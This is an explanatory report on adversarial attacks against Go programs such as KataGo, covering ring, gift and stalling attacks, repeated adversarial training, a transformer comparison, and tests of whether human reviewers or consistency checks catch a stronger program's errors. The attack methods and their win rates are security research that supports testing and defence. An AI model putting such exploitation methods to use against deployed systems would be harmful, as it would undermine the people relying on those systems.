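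Against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the cyclic adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12. This gives some indirect support to Wu's explanation, since it fits the idea that only large rings confuse the network. But a small board also leaves the adversary less room to surround a ring, so the result is also consistent with other explanations.

Wu also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program modelled on AlphaZero, badly misjudged rings in his test positions, so the error is not specific to KataGo's training. All these programs use convolutional networks and learn from self-play, and a member of Wang's team asked in the same discussion which of the two was responsible. Tseng and colleagues later found that a transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutions, was also vulnerable to ring attacks. This weakens the part of Wu's explanation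 that concerns convolutions, but the lack of training examples could affect either type of network.

### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a position. Each main layer of the network they studied has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. They compared the 2022 network with later versions trained on some ring positions, and also compared its activations for complete and broken rings.

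The versions were similar up to about layer 11. The most recent one then began to diverge, clearly from around layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board, which had not happened in the earlier layers. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the network fixed and broke the ring. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone.

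The control makes it likely that these channels respond to rings, but it doesn't show that they cause the error. The networks already differ several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the channels may only be where the effect is strongest. A difference across the whole board might even reflect the network's estimate of who is winning rather than its assessment of the ring. The analysis also doesn't show whether the network counts liberties the way Wu suggests.

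Other attempts to study Go networks have not settled this. In the discussion of Wu's hypothesis, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, said that one group had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting. She thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works.

More recent research has mostly studied chess, although *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) covers both games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's computation into features and uses the rules of chess to test what each one detects. The same approach could help in Go, because the rules define exactly how many liberties a group has. A feature that matched the liberty count for ordinary groups but was too high for rings would be good evidence for Wu's explanation.

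*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned priors can override look-ahead within the network. A network may therefore compute something useful about a position and still choose a move that doesn't reflect it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies activations from one position into the network's computation for another and checks whether the output changes. One could test KataGo in the same way by copying the layer-26 channels from a position with a broken ring into the computation for one with a complete ring. If KataGo's evaluation then became accurate, the channels would be part of the cause of its error. Wang and colleagues recommend these channels as a target for interventions of this kind but report no such test.

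## Do extra training or a different network remove the weakness?

Wu's explanation of the ring error suggests two remedies. If KataGo's network was trained on too few large rings, its developers can add more. If convolutions cause the error, a network without them should avoid it. Wu tried the first remedy in KataGo's official training run, and Tseng and colleagues tested both. Extra training stopped nearly every attack it covered, but adaptive attacks, which retrain the adversary against the defended program, repeatedly exposed other rings the network misjudged. The network without convolutions had the same weakness.

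### Ring positions in KataGo's training

In mid-December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from positions with rings. He chose the positions by hand from the cyclic adversary's games and added contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network could learn what makes a ring safe. When Go players found other kinds of ring positions, the training run included those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

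The network improved gradually over several months, and a tiny share of the training games stopped an attack that even a huge amount of search had not. Just before the change, the cyclic adversary had won all 50 games against KataGo's newest network with 200 visits. By May 2023, it won none of 50 games against a newer network with 32 visits, and about 6 per cent when that network played without search.

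Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the defended networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. When the network had 100,000 visits, the adversary won 7 of 40 games (17.5 per cent), which is compatible with a true rate between 7 and 33 per cent. It still won by capturing rings, but in the published example the ring lies along the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

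Retraining reduced the adversary's win rate against the undefended 2022 network, also with 4,096 visits, from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent. The two networks therefore seem to make errors on somewhat different rings. The adversary was still improving against the defended network when Wang and colleagues stopped its training to meet a conference deadline. They roughly estimated that it would need 10,000 GPU-days to win 90 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits.

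### Two more rounds against KataGo

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Since Wu's change, these networks had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training data as the May 2023 network. Both were superhuman with only 64 visits.

Their first cyclic adversary started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained for another 1,098 GPU-days. They called it the continuous adversary because they kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network. It beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536, according to both *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, and the full version of the paper. The paper's introduction also gives a win rate of 92 per cent for a retrained cyclic attack, but not the search budget.

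The original adversary won with rings of various shapes. The continuous adversary builds nearly the same group inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the extra training left fewer shapes that still worked against KataGo. The team's Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against KataGo with 512 visits. He succeeded only after adding his own trick, a threat to capture other stones, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger to its ring.

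### An attack without a ring

A second adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network. To find a new kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. After about 1,700 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits. They called this the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

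The attack uses the rule against repeating a board position, and works as follows:

1. The adversary prepares a spot next to one of its dead groups, and KataGo plays there, leaving two of its own stones open to capture.
2. The adversary captures both stones.
3. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but this would recreate an earlier position, so the rules forbid it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to make the dead group safe.

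KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the forbidden moves. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. In one sample game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98 per cent by move 24. It made its first gift, which was harmless, at move 206. Its gift at move 344 saved one of the adversary's groups, and its gift at move 366 decided the game.

Search protects KataGo much better against gifts than against rings, and the gift adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,024 visits. KataGo may have to save a ring many moves before it is captured, whereas a gift leads to disaster within a few moves. For a gift to work, KataGo must search the area enough to find the gift attractive, but not enough to see what follows. This balance is hard to achieve. The Go expert managed it only against KataGo without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

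A larger search budget can't be the main reason the adversaries succeeded. The gift adversary used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, but Tseng and colleagues also tested it and two others, described below, with smaller budgets. Even without search, the three won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which won 75 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. They called it the big adversary because its rings are larger and more elongated.

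The big adversary started from the same earlier program as the continuous one and needed only 293 GPU-days of further training. At 65,536 visits, it beat the December 2023 network in 35 per cent of games, compared with 27 per cent for the continuous adversary. The continuous adversary's lower win rate was therefore partly due to the attack it happened to learn. The Go expert also found the big adversary's attack easier to copy, and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

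### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had added new positions only after someone found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by training a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, which helped it keep its general skill. Once the defender's win rate stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it. This method needs no hand-picked positions, but the defender learns less from each game because most of a game comes before or after the critical moves.

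Each defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95 per cent of games with 256 visits. It remained strong against all the earlier adversaries, whose games were still in its training data. But it rarely won every game, and it stayed vulnerable with only 4 visits.

The defence made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though still far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network and lost 66 per cent of their games.

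The ninth adversary trained against this final defender, which was never trained against it in turn. It won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. (The paper's introduction gives 90 per cent, again without stating a search budget.) Every adversary in the series used rings, but the rings differed in size, location and the group inside them. The second adversary built a very large inner group, while the ninth used a small diamond of four stones. To a human these are minor variations, and the same defence works against all of them, but the network apparently learned to handle only particular kinds of ring.

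The ninth adversary had trained against every earlier version of the defender, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary that never saw those versions. It started from the same early program as the gift adversary, but rediscovered rings. As mentioned earlier, its win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096.

This adversary is named after atari, the Go term for being one move from capture, because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. It gets the defender to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a narrow gap between them, and it is normally a reliable connection because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can connect through the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut a joint. The defender responds by connecting,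 which fills its own last safe liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The defender could have escaped by capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari.

Another new adversary, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns, and according to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, it depends on a default KataGo setting that discourages passing. Changing the setting defeats this adversary, but Tseng and colleagues expect they would have found another cyclic attack if they had trained with the setting changed.

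A well-trained defender can remain vulnerable even with heavy search. Although the win rates at 4,096 visits were low, the ninth adversary won 42 per cent of its games against the same defender with 16 times as much search. None of these three adversaries had trained against more than 512 visits, and it is hard to predict which attacks will keep working at larger search budgets. The original cyclic adversary also became effective against heavy search only late in its training.

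The ninth adversary also won 36 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The two defences used different training methods but left some of the same errors.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether convolutions cause the error. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches. Every layer can compare patches from anywhere on the board, so information doesn't have to pass from point to point around a ring, the way Wu says it does in a convolutional network.

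The transformer trained only on its own self-play games, so it couldn't have inherited the error by copying a convolutional program. It needed much more search than KataGo to play well. At 32,768 visits, it was roughly as strong as the best humans. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a third page on the project's website. It lost the other game after misplaying a complicated opening, which KataGo had learned from specially added positions.

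Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of retraining, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. It was also very effective against a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison, so the weakness it exploited isn't peculiar to transformers.

A simple lack of depth doesn't explain the transformer's weakness well. If its 16 layers were too few to analyse a large ring, it should have done better on small boards, but the attack still worked on a 13-by-13 board. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11-by-11 position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid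 the error.

The experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolutions, but they may still contribute to it in KataGo, because two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons. The transformer may have been slightly more robust, since the convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, built around the same time. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some.

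Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct an error they share. Their training records fit this view, since the transformer became vulnerable early and never recovered, and both networks grew more vulnerable as they became stronger. But the transformer used KataGo's inputs, output layers and training method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of self-play from that of the other features the networks share. Doing so would require testing a strong Go program that had learned in some other way.

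### What the defences achieved

The table compares the main attacks. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of them. A dash means the paper's main table has no figure for that budget. The last column compares the total computation used to train the adversary with the total used to train the network it attacked.

| Attack | Network under attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative training computation |
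|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo 2022, undefended | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Retrained cyclic | KataGo May 2023 | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| Gift | KataGo December 2023 | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Continuous | KataGo December 2023 | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Big | KataGo May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth adversary | Nine-round defender | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | Nine-round defender | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
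| Stalling | Nine-round defender | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Retrained cyclic | Transformer | – | – | 78% | 467% |

These win rates are hard to compare directly because the networks differ in strength at the same number of visits. The December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits, while the transformer needs around 65,536. The original cyclic adversary also trained against opponents using up to 131,072 visits, while those that attacked defended networks or the transformer trained against at most 2,048. More training against heavy search might have raised their win rates.

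The computation figures include the training of the earlier adversaries from which each attack started. They are also based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation than Wang and colleagues used, which is why the original attack appears here as 10 per cent instead of 14. The transformer's figure is so high because training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days.

The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks at large search budgets. The original adversary used 2,223 GPU-days to reach a 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits. The four cyclic adversaries that did best against defended networks at this budget used between 3,378 and 7,337 GPU-days in total, and won 47 to 75 per cent of their games. However, an attacker who already has a cyclic adversary may need much less compute, as with the big adversary. At small search budgets, the defence may not have increased the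 compute needed at all. The atari adversary took about 500 GPU-days to win over 60 per cent of its games against the nine-round defender at 256 visits, which was faster than the original adversary progressed against the undefended network.

Search also helps a defended network more than an undefended one. The nine-round defender won most of its games against the ninth adversary at 65,536 visits, while the undefended network lost 72 per cent of its games to the original adversary at ten million visits. The original adversary trained for longer against search, which may explain part of this gap.

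Doubling the search budget helps more against some attacks than others. In Elo calculated from the win rates, the defended networks gained about 30 to 70 points per doubling against the ninth, big and continuous adversaries, while the undefended network gained about 40 against the original adversary. The nine-round defender gained nearly 300 against the atari and stalling adversaries. Extra training may therefore have left some attacks that more search can easily stop, and others against which each doubling helps as little as before.

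Tseng and colleagues measured how much search each defended network needed to beat a copy of itself that used 512 visits. Each network needed more search than that to beat the strongest adversaries, so by this standard too, search corrects the remaining errors inefficiently.

Training a defender against a known attack takes much less compute than training the adversary that finds it. Across the nine rounds, the defenders took 282 GPU-days to train and the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues see this as a reason for some optimism, because a defender could train against many more attacks if someone found a way to generate them with less compute. A defender that learned a general rule from a few examples would need to train against fewer attacks.

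They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, which might expose ring attacks before deployment. Another option is to keep updating the program while an attacker is learning to exploit it. The attacker could then no longer practise against a fixed opponent, although anyone running their own copy of an open-source program could still stop its updates.

### KataGo since these tests

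KataGo's networks have changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues tested them. In May 2024, the project began releasing stronger 28-block networks, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack because their modified code couldn't yet run them. Volunteers continued to supply training games in 2025, and KataGo's training site required them to switch to a new data format that May. A year later, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, the training run was still improving the program. By late August 2026, the latest release was version 1.18.1.

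KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by a website that analyses players' games with KataGo, reports significantly stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and at nearly the same speed, as well as fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is weak evidence about how the new networks handle rings, because it is a service provider's description of ordinary analysis.

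The earlier transformer experiment doesn't settle the question either. That transformer was weaker than a convolutional network at the same search budget, while KataGo's new one is apparently stronger, so the two may differ in other ways. Changing to a transformer didn't remove the weakness in the earlier program, and greater strength has not reliably removed it in any of the networks tested. Playing the existing adversaries against the new networks would be an easy first test. If the adversaries lost, the May 2023 and May 2024 results suggest that someone would still have to retrain an adversary against the new networks before concluding that the weakness was gone.

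## Can human reviewers recognise the errors that remain?

Neither search nor extra training removes all of KataGo's errors, so anyone who relies on the program may want a person to check its moves. Lan and colleagues showed adversarial states to three amateur Go players to test whether people can recognise such errors. The players recognised every blunder the networks made without search, but only 70 per cent of those made with search.

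### Two tests with amateur players

The stone-adding attack runs without a human judge, so Lan and colleagues had to check afterwards that people could follow its results. They gave 100 random examples from all their experiments to players ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. Dan ranks are higher than kyu ranks and rise with skill, so the 5-dan player was the strongest.

In the first test, the players saw the original board and the added stones, and judged whether the stones were meaningless. They quickly confirmed that they were in 90 per cent of the examples. After more thought and some discussion, they agreed that the stones in the other 10 per cent were meaningless too. One of these harder examples was the capturing stone mentioned earlier, where the players had to count both sides' territory carefully to establish that the stone doesn't change the winner.

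For value attacks, a reviewer needs to judge little more than whether the added stones change anything. If they don't, two very different estimates of the winning chances can't both be right, and the reviewer can see this without knowing who is ahead.

In the second test, which covered policy attacks, the players saw the original board with the program's move and the altered board with its new move. When the program had played without search, they could always tell that the new move turned a win into a loss, but when it had used search, they could tell in only 70 per cent of cases.

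Lan and colleagues attribute the gap to search. A program that looks ahead tends to avoid clearly wrong moves, so its remaining errors are subtler. In their example, White can save a group of stones by playing at a particular point. After the attack adds two irrelevant stones, a program with 100 visits plays elsewhere, and the group is lost. To confirm the mistake, a person has to work out that the group can no longer survive, which is hard even for someone who knows the right move.

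The explanation is plausible, but some of the unrecognised errors may not be errors. When people can't confirm a blunder, the only evidence for it is the evaluation of the examiner, which is itself KataGo with 800 visits. Policy attacks also needed far more examiner evaluations when KataGo used search, averaging 41,702 per game against KataGo with 50 visits, compared with 869 without search. The more positions the examiner checks, the more chances it has to misclassify a sound move as a blunder.

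In their abstract, Lan and colleagues write that the program played an obviously inferior move in 90 per cent of the examples. But in the main text, 90 per cent is the share of examples in which the players quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless. Both statements could be true. If a third of the moves in the second test came from programs with search, the rates of 100 and 70 per cent would average 90. But the paper doesn't give this share, so the separate figures in the main text are safer to use.

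The abstract also describes the mistakes as obvious even to beginners. The tests can't support this, because a 2-kyu player is far from a beginner.

### A hint, and no sound moves for comparison

The figure of 70 per cent is imprecise because Lan and colleagues don't state how many of the moves came from programs with search. If there were 10 such moves, the true rate could lie between 35 and 93 per cent, or between 55 and 82 per cent if there were 50. They also give only a combined result for the three players, so we can't tell whether the 5-dan player recognised more errors than the 2-kyu player.

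The test was easier than checking a program's moves in a real game. The players saw the good move from the original board next to the program's new move, so they only had to decide which was more important. Lan and colleagues had noticed that people could judge most examples immediately with this hint, and they designed the attack's success criteria around it. They also chose their numerical tolerances partly because they made the results easier for people to understand. Someone reviewing an ordinary game has no second board for comparison and doesn't know whether a given move is a mistake.

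Lan and colleagues don't report including any sound moves as controls, so a player who called every move a blunder would have scored 100 per cent. The three players evidently didn't do this, since they failed to condemn 30 per cent of the moves that programs chose with search. But we can't tell from the test how often they would have condemned a good move.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied AI advice outside games. The advice was correct in 75 per cent of trials. Participants rejected wrong advice in 9.7 per cent of all trials and correct advice in 20.8 per cent, for a total of 30.5 per cent. They therefore rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and about 28 per cent of the correct advice.

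Overall, the participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 64 per cent of trials. They would have reached 75 per cent by accepting all the advice. More detailed advice and explanations made them accept the AI's advice more often, but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. These rates may not apply to Go players, but they show that people can catch a fair share of errors and still do worse than if they had accepted everything.

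False alarms are a particular concern when a program plays better than its reviewers. Lan and colleagues mention that even professionals learn new strategies from Go programs. A reviewer who rejected every strange move would also reject the ones worth learning from.

### A trap that is easy for people to see

Ring attacks exploit errors that can survive extensive search but may be obvious to people. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team thought that a human would easily see and avoid the cyclic adversary's trap, and that anyone who normally played as well as KataGo would find the saving moves trivial. Yet KataGo can miss such traps even with a billion visits.

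The two results are compatible if search and people fail for different reasons. In Lan and colleagues' example, what will happen to a group is hard for both to work out. In a ring position, KataGo's network greatly overestimates how safe the group is. People don't make this mistake, so they may see in a few moments what the program's search takes a very long time to find.

The evidence that people see the trap is weaker than the evidence that KataGo misses it. It comes mainly from one expert, who studied the games already knowing how KataGo had lost, which makes the danger easier to see. Wang and colleagues report no test in which players who had never heard of the attack chose moves in ring positions.

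The adversary's novice rank on KGS means that weak players beat it regularly, which is some indirect evidence that people can recognise the danger in its attack. But a player who never built a large ring could have won without recognising any danger.

Someone reviewing KataGo's moves one at a time might also miss the problem, because no single move has to look strange. In one game that the expert played against KataGo with 100,000 visits, KataGo's best move by move 95 was to complete the ring. A reviewer would have been right to approve that move. KataGo went wrong later, when it kept playing elsewhere while the danger to the ring grew. To catch this, a reviewer has to consider the threats KataGo leaves unanswered as well as the moves it plays.

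### People who carried out the attack

The expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned the cyclic strategy by studying records of the adversary's games, then used it without help from a computer. While he set up and surrounded the ring, he also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises attackers to continue even if they count the liberties and conclude that the program will capture first, because the program will probably play elsewhere. The attack therefore depends on knowing how the program will fail, and a competent human opponent would defend.

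Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. That result is compatible with a true win rate between 68 and almost 100 per cent.

He also won after giving the same program 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones, extra stones a player receives at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps at move 141, and the program could easily have saved its group. It found none of the ways out and resigned at move 227.

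He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits with the same method. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat two more programs, FineArt and Sai.

Carrying out the attack takes much more skill than seeing the danger. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess, and warns that most readers could not repeat his wins. Pelrine found the later attacks of the continuous and gift adversaries even harder to copy.

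### Finding, confirming and explaining an error

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have since played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weakness with rings in the years before the adversary did, even though people can easily see the danger.

One likely reason is that large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu wrote that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play and usually makes the Go news. Most users would never have seen KataGo face this problem. If they had, KataGo would probably have shown them a winning chance above 99 per cent, and they would have had no reason to look more closely.

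Finding an error can be far harder than confirming it, so people may be able to recognise an error that they would never come across. The ring attack was found only through a long training run that took a lot of compute, while a person may need only a moment to see that a ring is in danger. Similarly, with added stones, policy attacks on KataGo with 50 visits had to try an average of 89,512 altered positions per game, but the amateurs correctly judged most of the results they saw.

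Confirmation can be slow, however. When Wang and colleagues tested larger search budgets on decisive positions, they kept the samples small because Pelrine had to analyse each position by hand.

A person can also confirm errors without being able to explain what they have in common. Pelrine reviewed about 200 games from different stages of the adversary's training. Whenever the adversary beat a KataGo network with the passing rule, he could point to a capture that KataGo had misjudged. But he found no consistent strategy in the earliest games. People could learn the attack only after the adversary had settled on a pattern they could describe.

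The adversary might never have found such a pattern. A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a hypothetical adversary that plays reasonable moves, gets slightly poor replies and eventually wins, without any strategy that a human could identify. In that case, people could tell from the score that the program had lost, but not where it went wrong. The 30 per cent of moves that Lan and colleagues' players couldn't judge are closer to this case than the ring attacks are.

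Explaining why a move loses is also different from explaining why the program chose it. With rings, the move loses simply because the group will run out of liberties. Why the program chose it is still uncertain, because Wu's account of how the network miscounts liberties remains a hypothesis.

A reviewer can reject a move without the second explanation. Someone who knows that a ring can be captured can apply this to the new shapes that later adversaries used, which KataGo's networks often could not do. But knowing about rings doesn't prepare a reviewer for the gift attack, which doesn't use them.

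### Judging a stronger player's advice

A person who reviews KataGo's moves has to judge a much stronger player. Chess would be a good place to study this, since strong programs are free and every move has a reliable evaluation, but few experiments have done so. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026. Only seven measured how well people and AI systems work together, none of them with a language model, and ten examined how players assess their own confidence, errors or reasoning. Ciancarini and Pareschi also point out that a person may play better with a program's help while the two together still play no better than the program alone.

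Several experiments with advice measure something other than judgement:

- *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) assigned 68 people with basic knowledge of chess to four groups, some of which received suggested moves with or without reasons. It rated the moves they played, which doesn't show whether they would have rejected a bad suggestion.
- *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found that the best move isn't always the best advice. When help was limited, low- and mid-rated players did better with suggestions that took account of how they would play afterwards. But the experiment assumed that players followed every suggestion exactly, so it could not test whether they recognised bad ones.
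- *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) gave players AI advice in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Even novices didn't follow the advice blindly. This is encouraging, but people can reject advice often without rejecting the right advice.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the question. Participants played six games and received recommendations from AI advisers at every decision. After each game, they rated their trust in each adviser and described situations where they thought it was wrong. A similar experiment in Go could show whether people trace a captured ring back to the moves that left it undefended.

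### Deception Chess

The most relevant chess experiment is also one of the smallest. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, had three stronger advisers. Alex knew that one was honest and the other two wanted him to lose, but he did not know which was which. He played against the chess program Komodo 12, set to a modest level.

Zane, the honest adviser, roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the program's at 1200 to 1300, and the advisers' at up to 1600. Without help, Alex would score about 9 per cent against the program on those figures. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the wrong adviser was the honest one.

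Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of a good one himself, and he recognised many good moves that he would not otherwise have considered. The players in the second test by Lan and colleagues also compared two moves.

Agreement among the advisers was a poor guide at two important moments. On move 17, a deceptive adviser suggested a pawn advance that was White's first big mistake, and the others hardly objected. On move 21, most of the advisers favoured a queen move. One of the deceptive advisers privately agreed that it was best but argued against it, inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played something safer. An engine later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped, so the deceptive adviser had accidentally given good advice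 and the honest one bad advice.

Suspicion also led Alex to reject honest advice. On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler position that he thought was winning. The others distrusted the sacrifice, and Alex chose another move. He was far enough ahead to win anyway, but a similar decision could have lost him a closer game.

The win is weak evidence that people can judge much stronger advisers. The deceptive advisers mostly suggested good moves at first to gain Alex's trust, and one said the program collapsed before he could do real damage. Zane would also have preferred a larger gap in skill. The gap between KataGo and an amateur reviewer is far larger, and *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the move sequences chess engines recommend are often too complex for most players to follow.

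Zane organised only one more game, and the advised player lost it. The player was new to chess and short of time. He made the decisive mistake by following a deceptive adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser had called the move a terrible blunder.

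## How can reviewers find errors they would not notice unaided?

Someone who looks through a program's moves one by one has no reason to stop at most of them. An aid can pick out the few moves worth a closer look, or settle a dispute about one of them. The main aids miss different errors:

| Aid | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Every error in a solved position | Errors in all other positions |
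| Consistency check | Evaluations that contradict each other | Errors the program makes consistently |
| Larger search budget | Errors that deeper look-ahead corrects | Errors the examiner shares |
| Playing the line out | Wrong estimates of who is winning | Dangers that neither side notices |
| Trained adversary | Weaknesses that nobody suspected | Weaknesses it doesn't happen to exploit |

### Positions with known answers

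Chess endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. A move is an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Checking a move against a tablebase takes no judgement, so neither the reviewer nor an examiner can get it wrong.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tables to test Leela Chess Zero on nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, covering every position in which the choice of move could change the result. With three pieces, Leela's strong network made five errors without search and none with 400 visits. The table shows its errors with four pieces (each side has a king and the piece named).

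| Endgame | Positions | Errors without search | Errors with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

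A small search removed over 98 per cent of the errors, and more search removed most of the rest. In winning positions with one pawn each, the error rate fell from 0.0102 per cent at 400 visits to 0.0033 at 800 and 0.0015 at 1,600. An early, weak network erred in 10 per cent of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.8 per cent with 400 visits. These rates give every position equal weight, including many that would never come up in a game, so they don't measure how often Leela errs in actual play.

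Haque and colleagues examined the queen-against-rook endgame more closely. The errors that remained after 400 search visits were all in positions where the result was many moves away. These are probably also the hardest errors for a person to confirm.

Search occasionally made Leela's play worse. In one position, its policy network slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but its value network rated a king move that only draws higher. Leela played the king move at 1,600 visits and did not settle on the pawn move until about 2,700. Haque (2021) concluded in a master's thesis that search does worse than no search if the value network is badly wrong throughout the positions that follow a move.

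Exact answers are available for only a small part of either game. According to a University of Alberta (2024) presentation, no human or computer knows perfect play in openings and middle games. Go has exact solvers for some endgame puzzles and for life-and-death problems, where the question is whether a group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a problem that is difficult even for experienced players. The faster of two solvers proved the answer in 46,557 search steps, although the network's evaluations of some positions along the way were the opposite of the truth. A proof like this would settle whether a ring is safe, but the study used problems from a book, and a ring can span much of the board.

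### Checks that need no right answer

A consistency check compares a program's evaluations of two positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, and a reviewer can tell this without knowing the right value. The stone-adding attack on Go programs uses the same idea, but an examiner must confirm that the two positions are equivalent. In chess, the rules guarantee that some positions are equivalent.

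In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero:

- **Rotated or reflected board.** Without pawns or castling, the orientation of the board makes no difference.
- **Swapped sides.** If White and Black exchange positions and the other player is to move, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
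- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the program's own best move.

The first check used 200,000 generated positions, and each of the others used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount when Leela used 400 visits.

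| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
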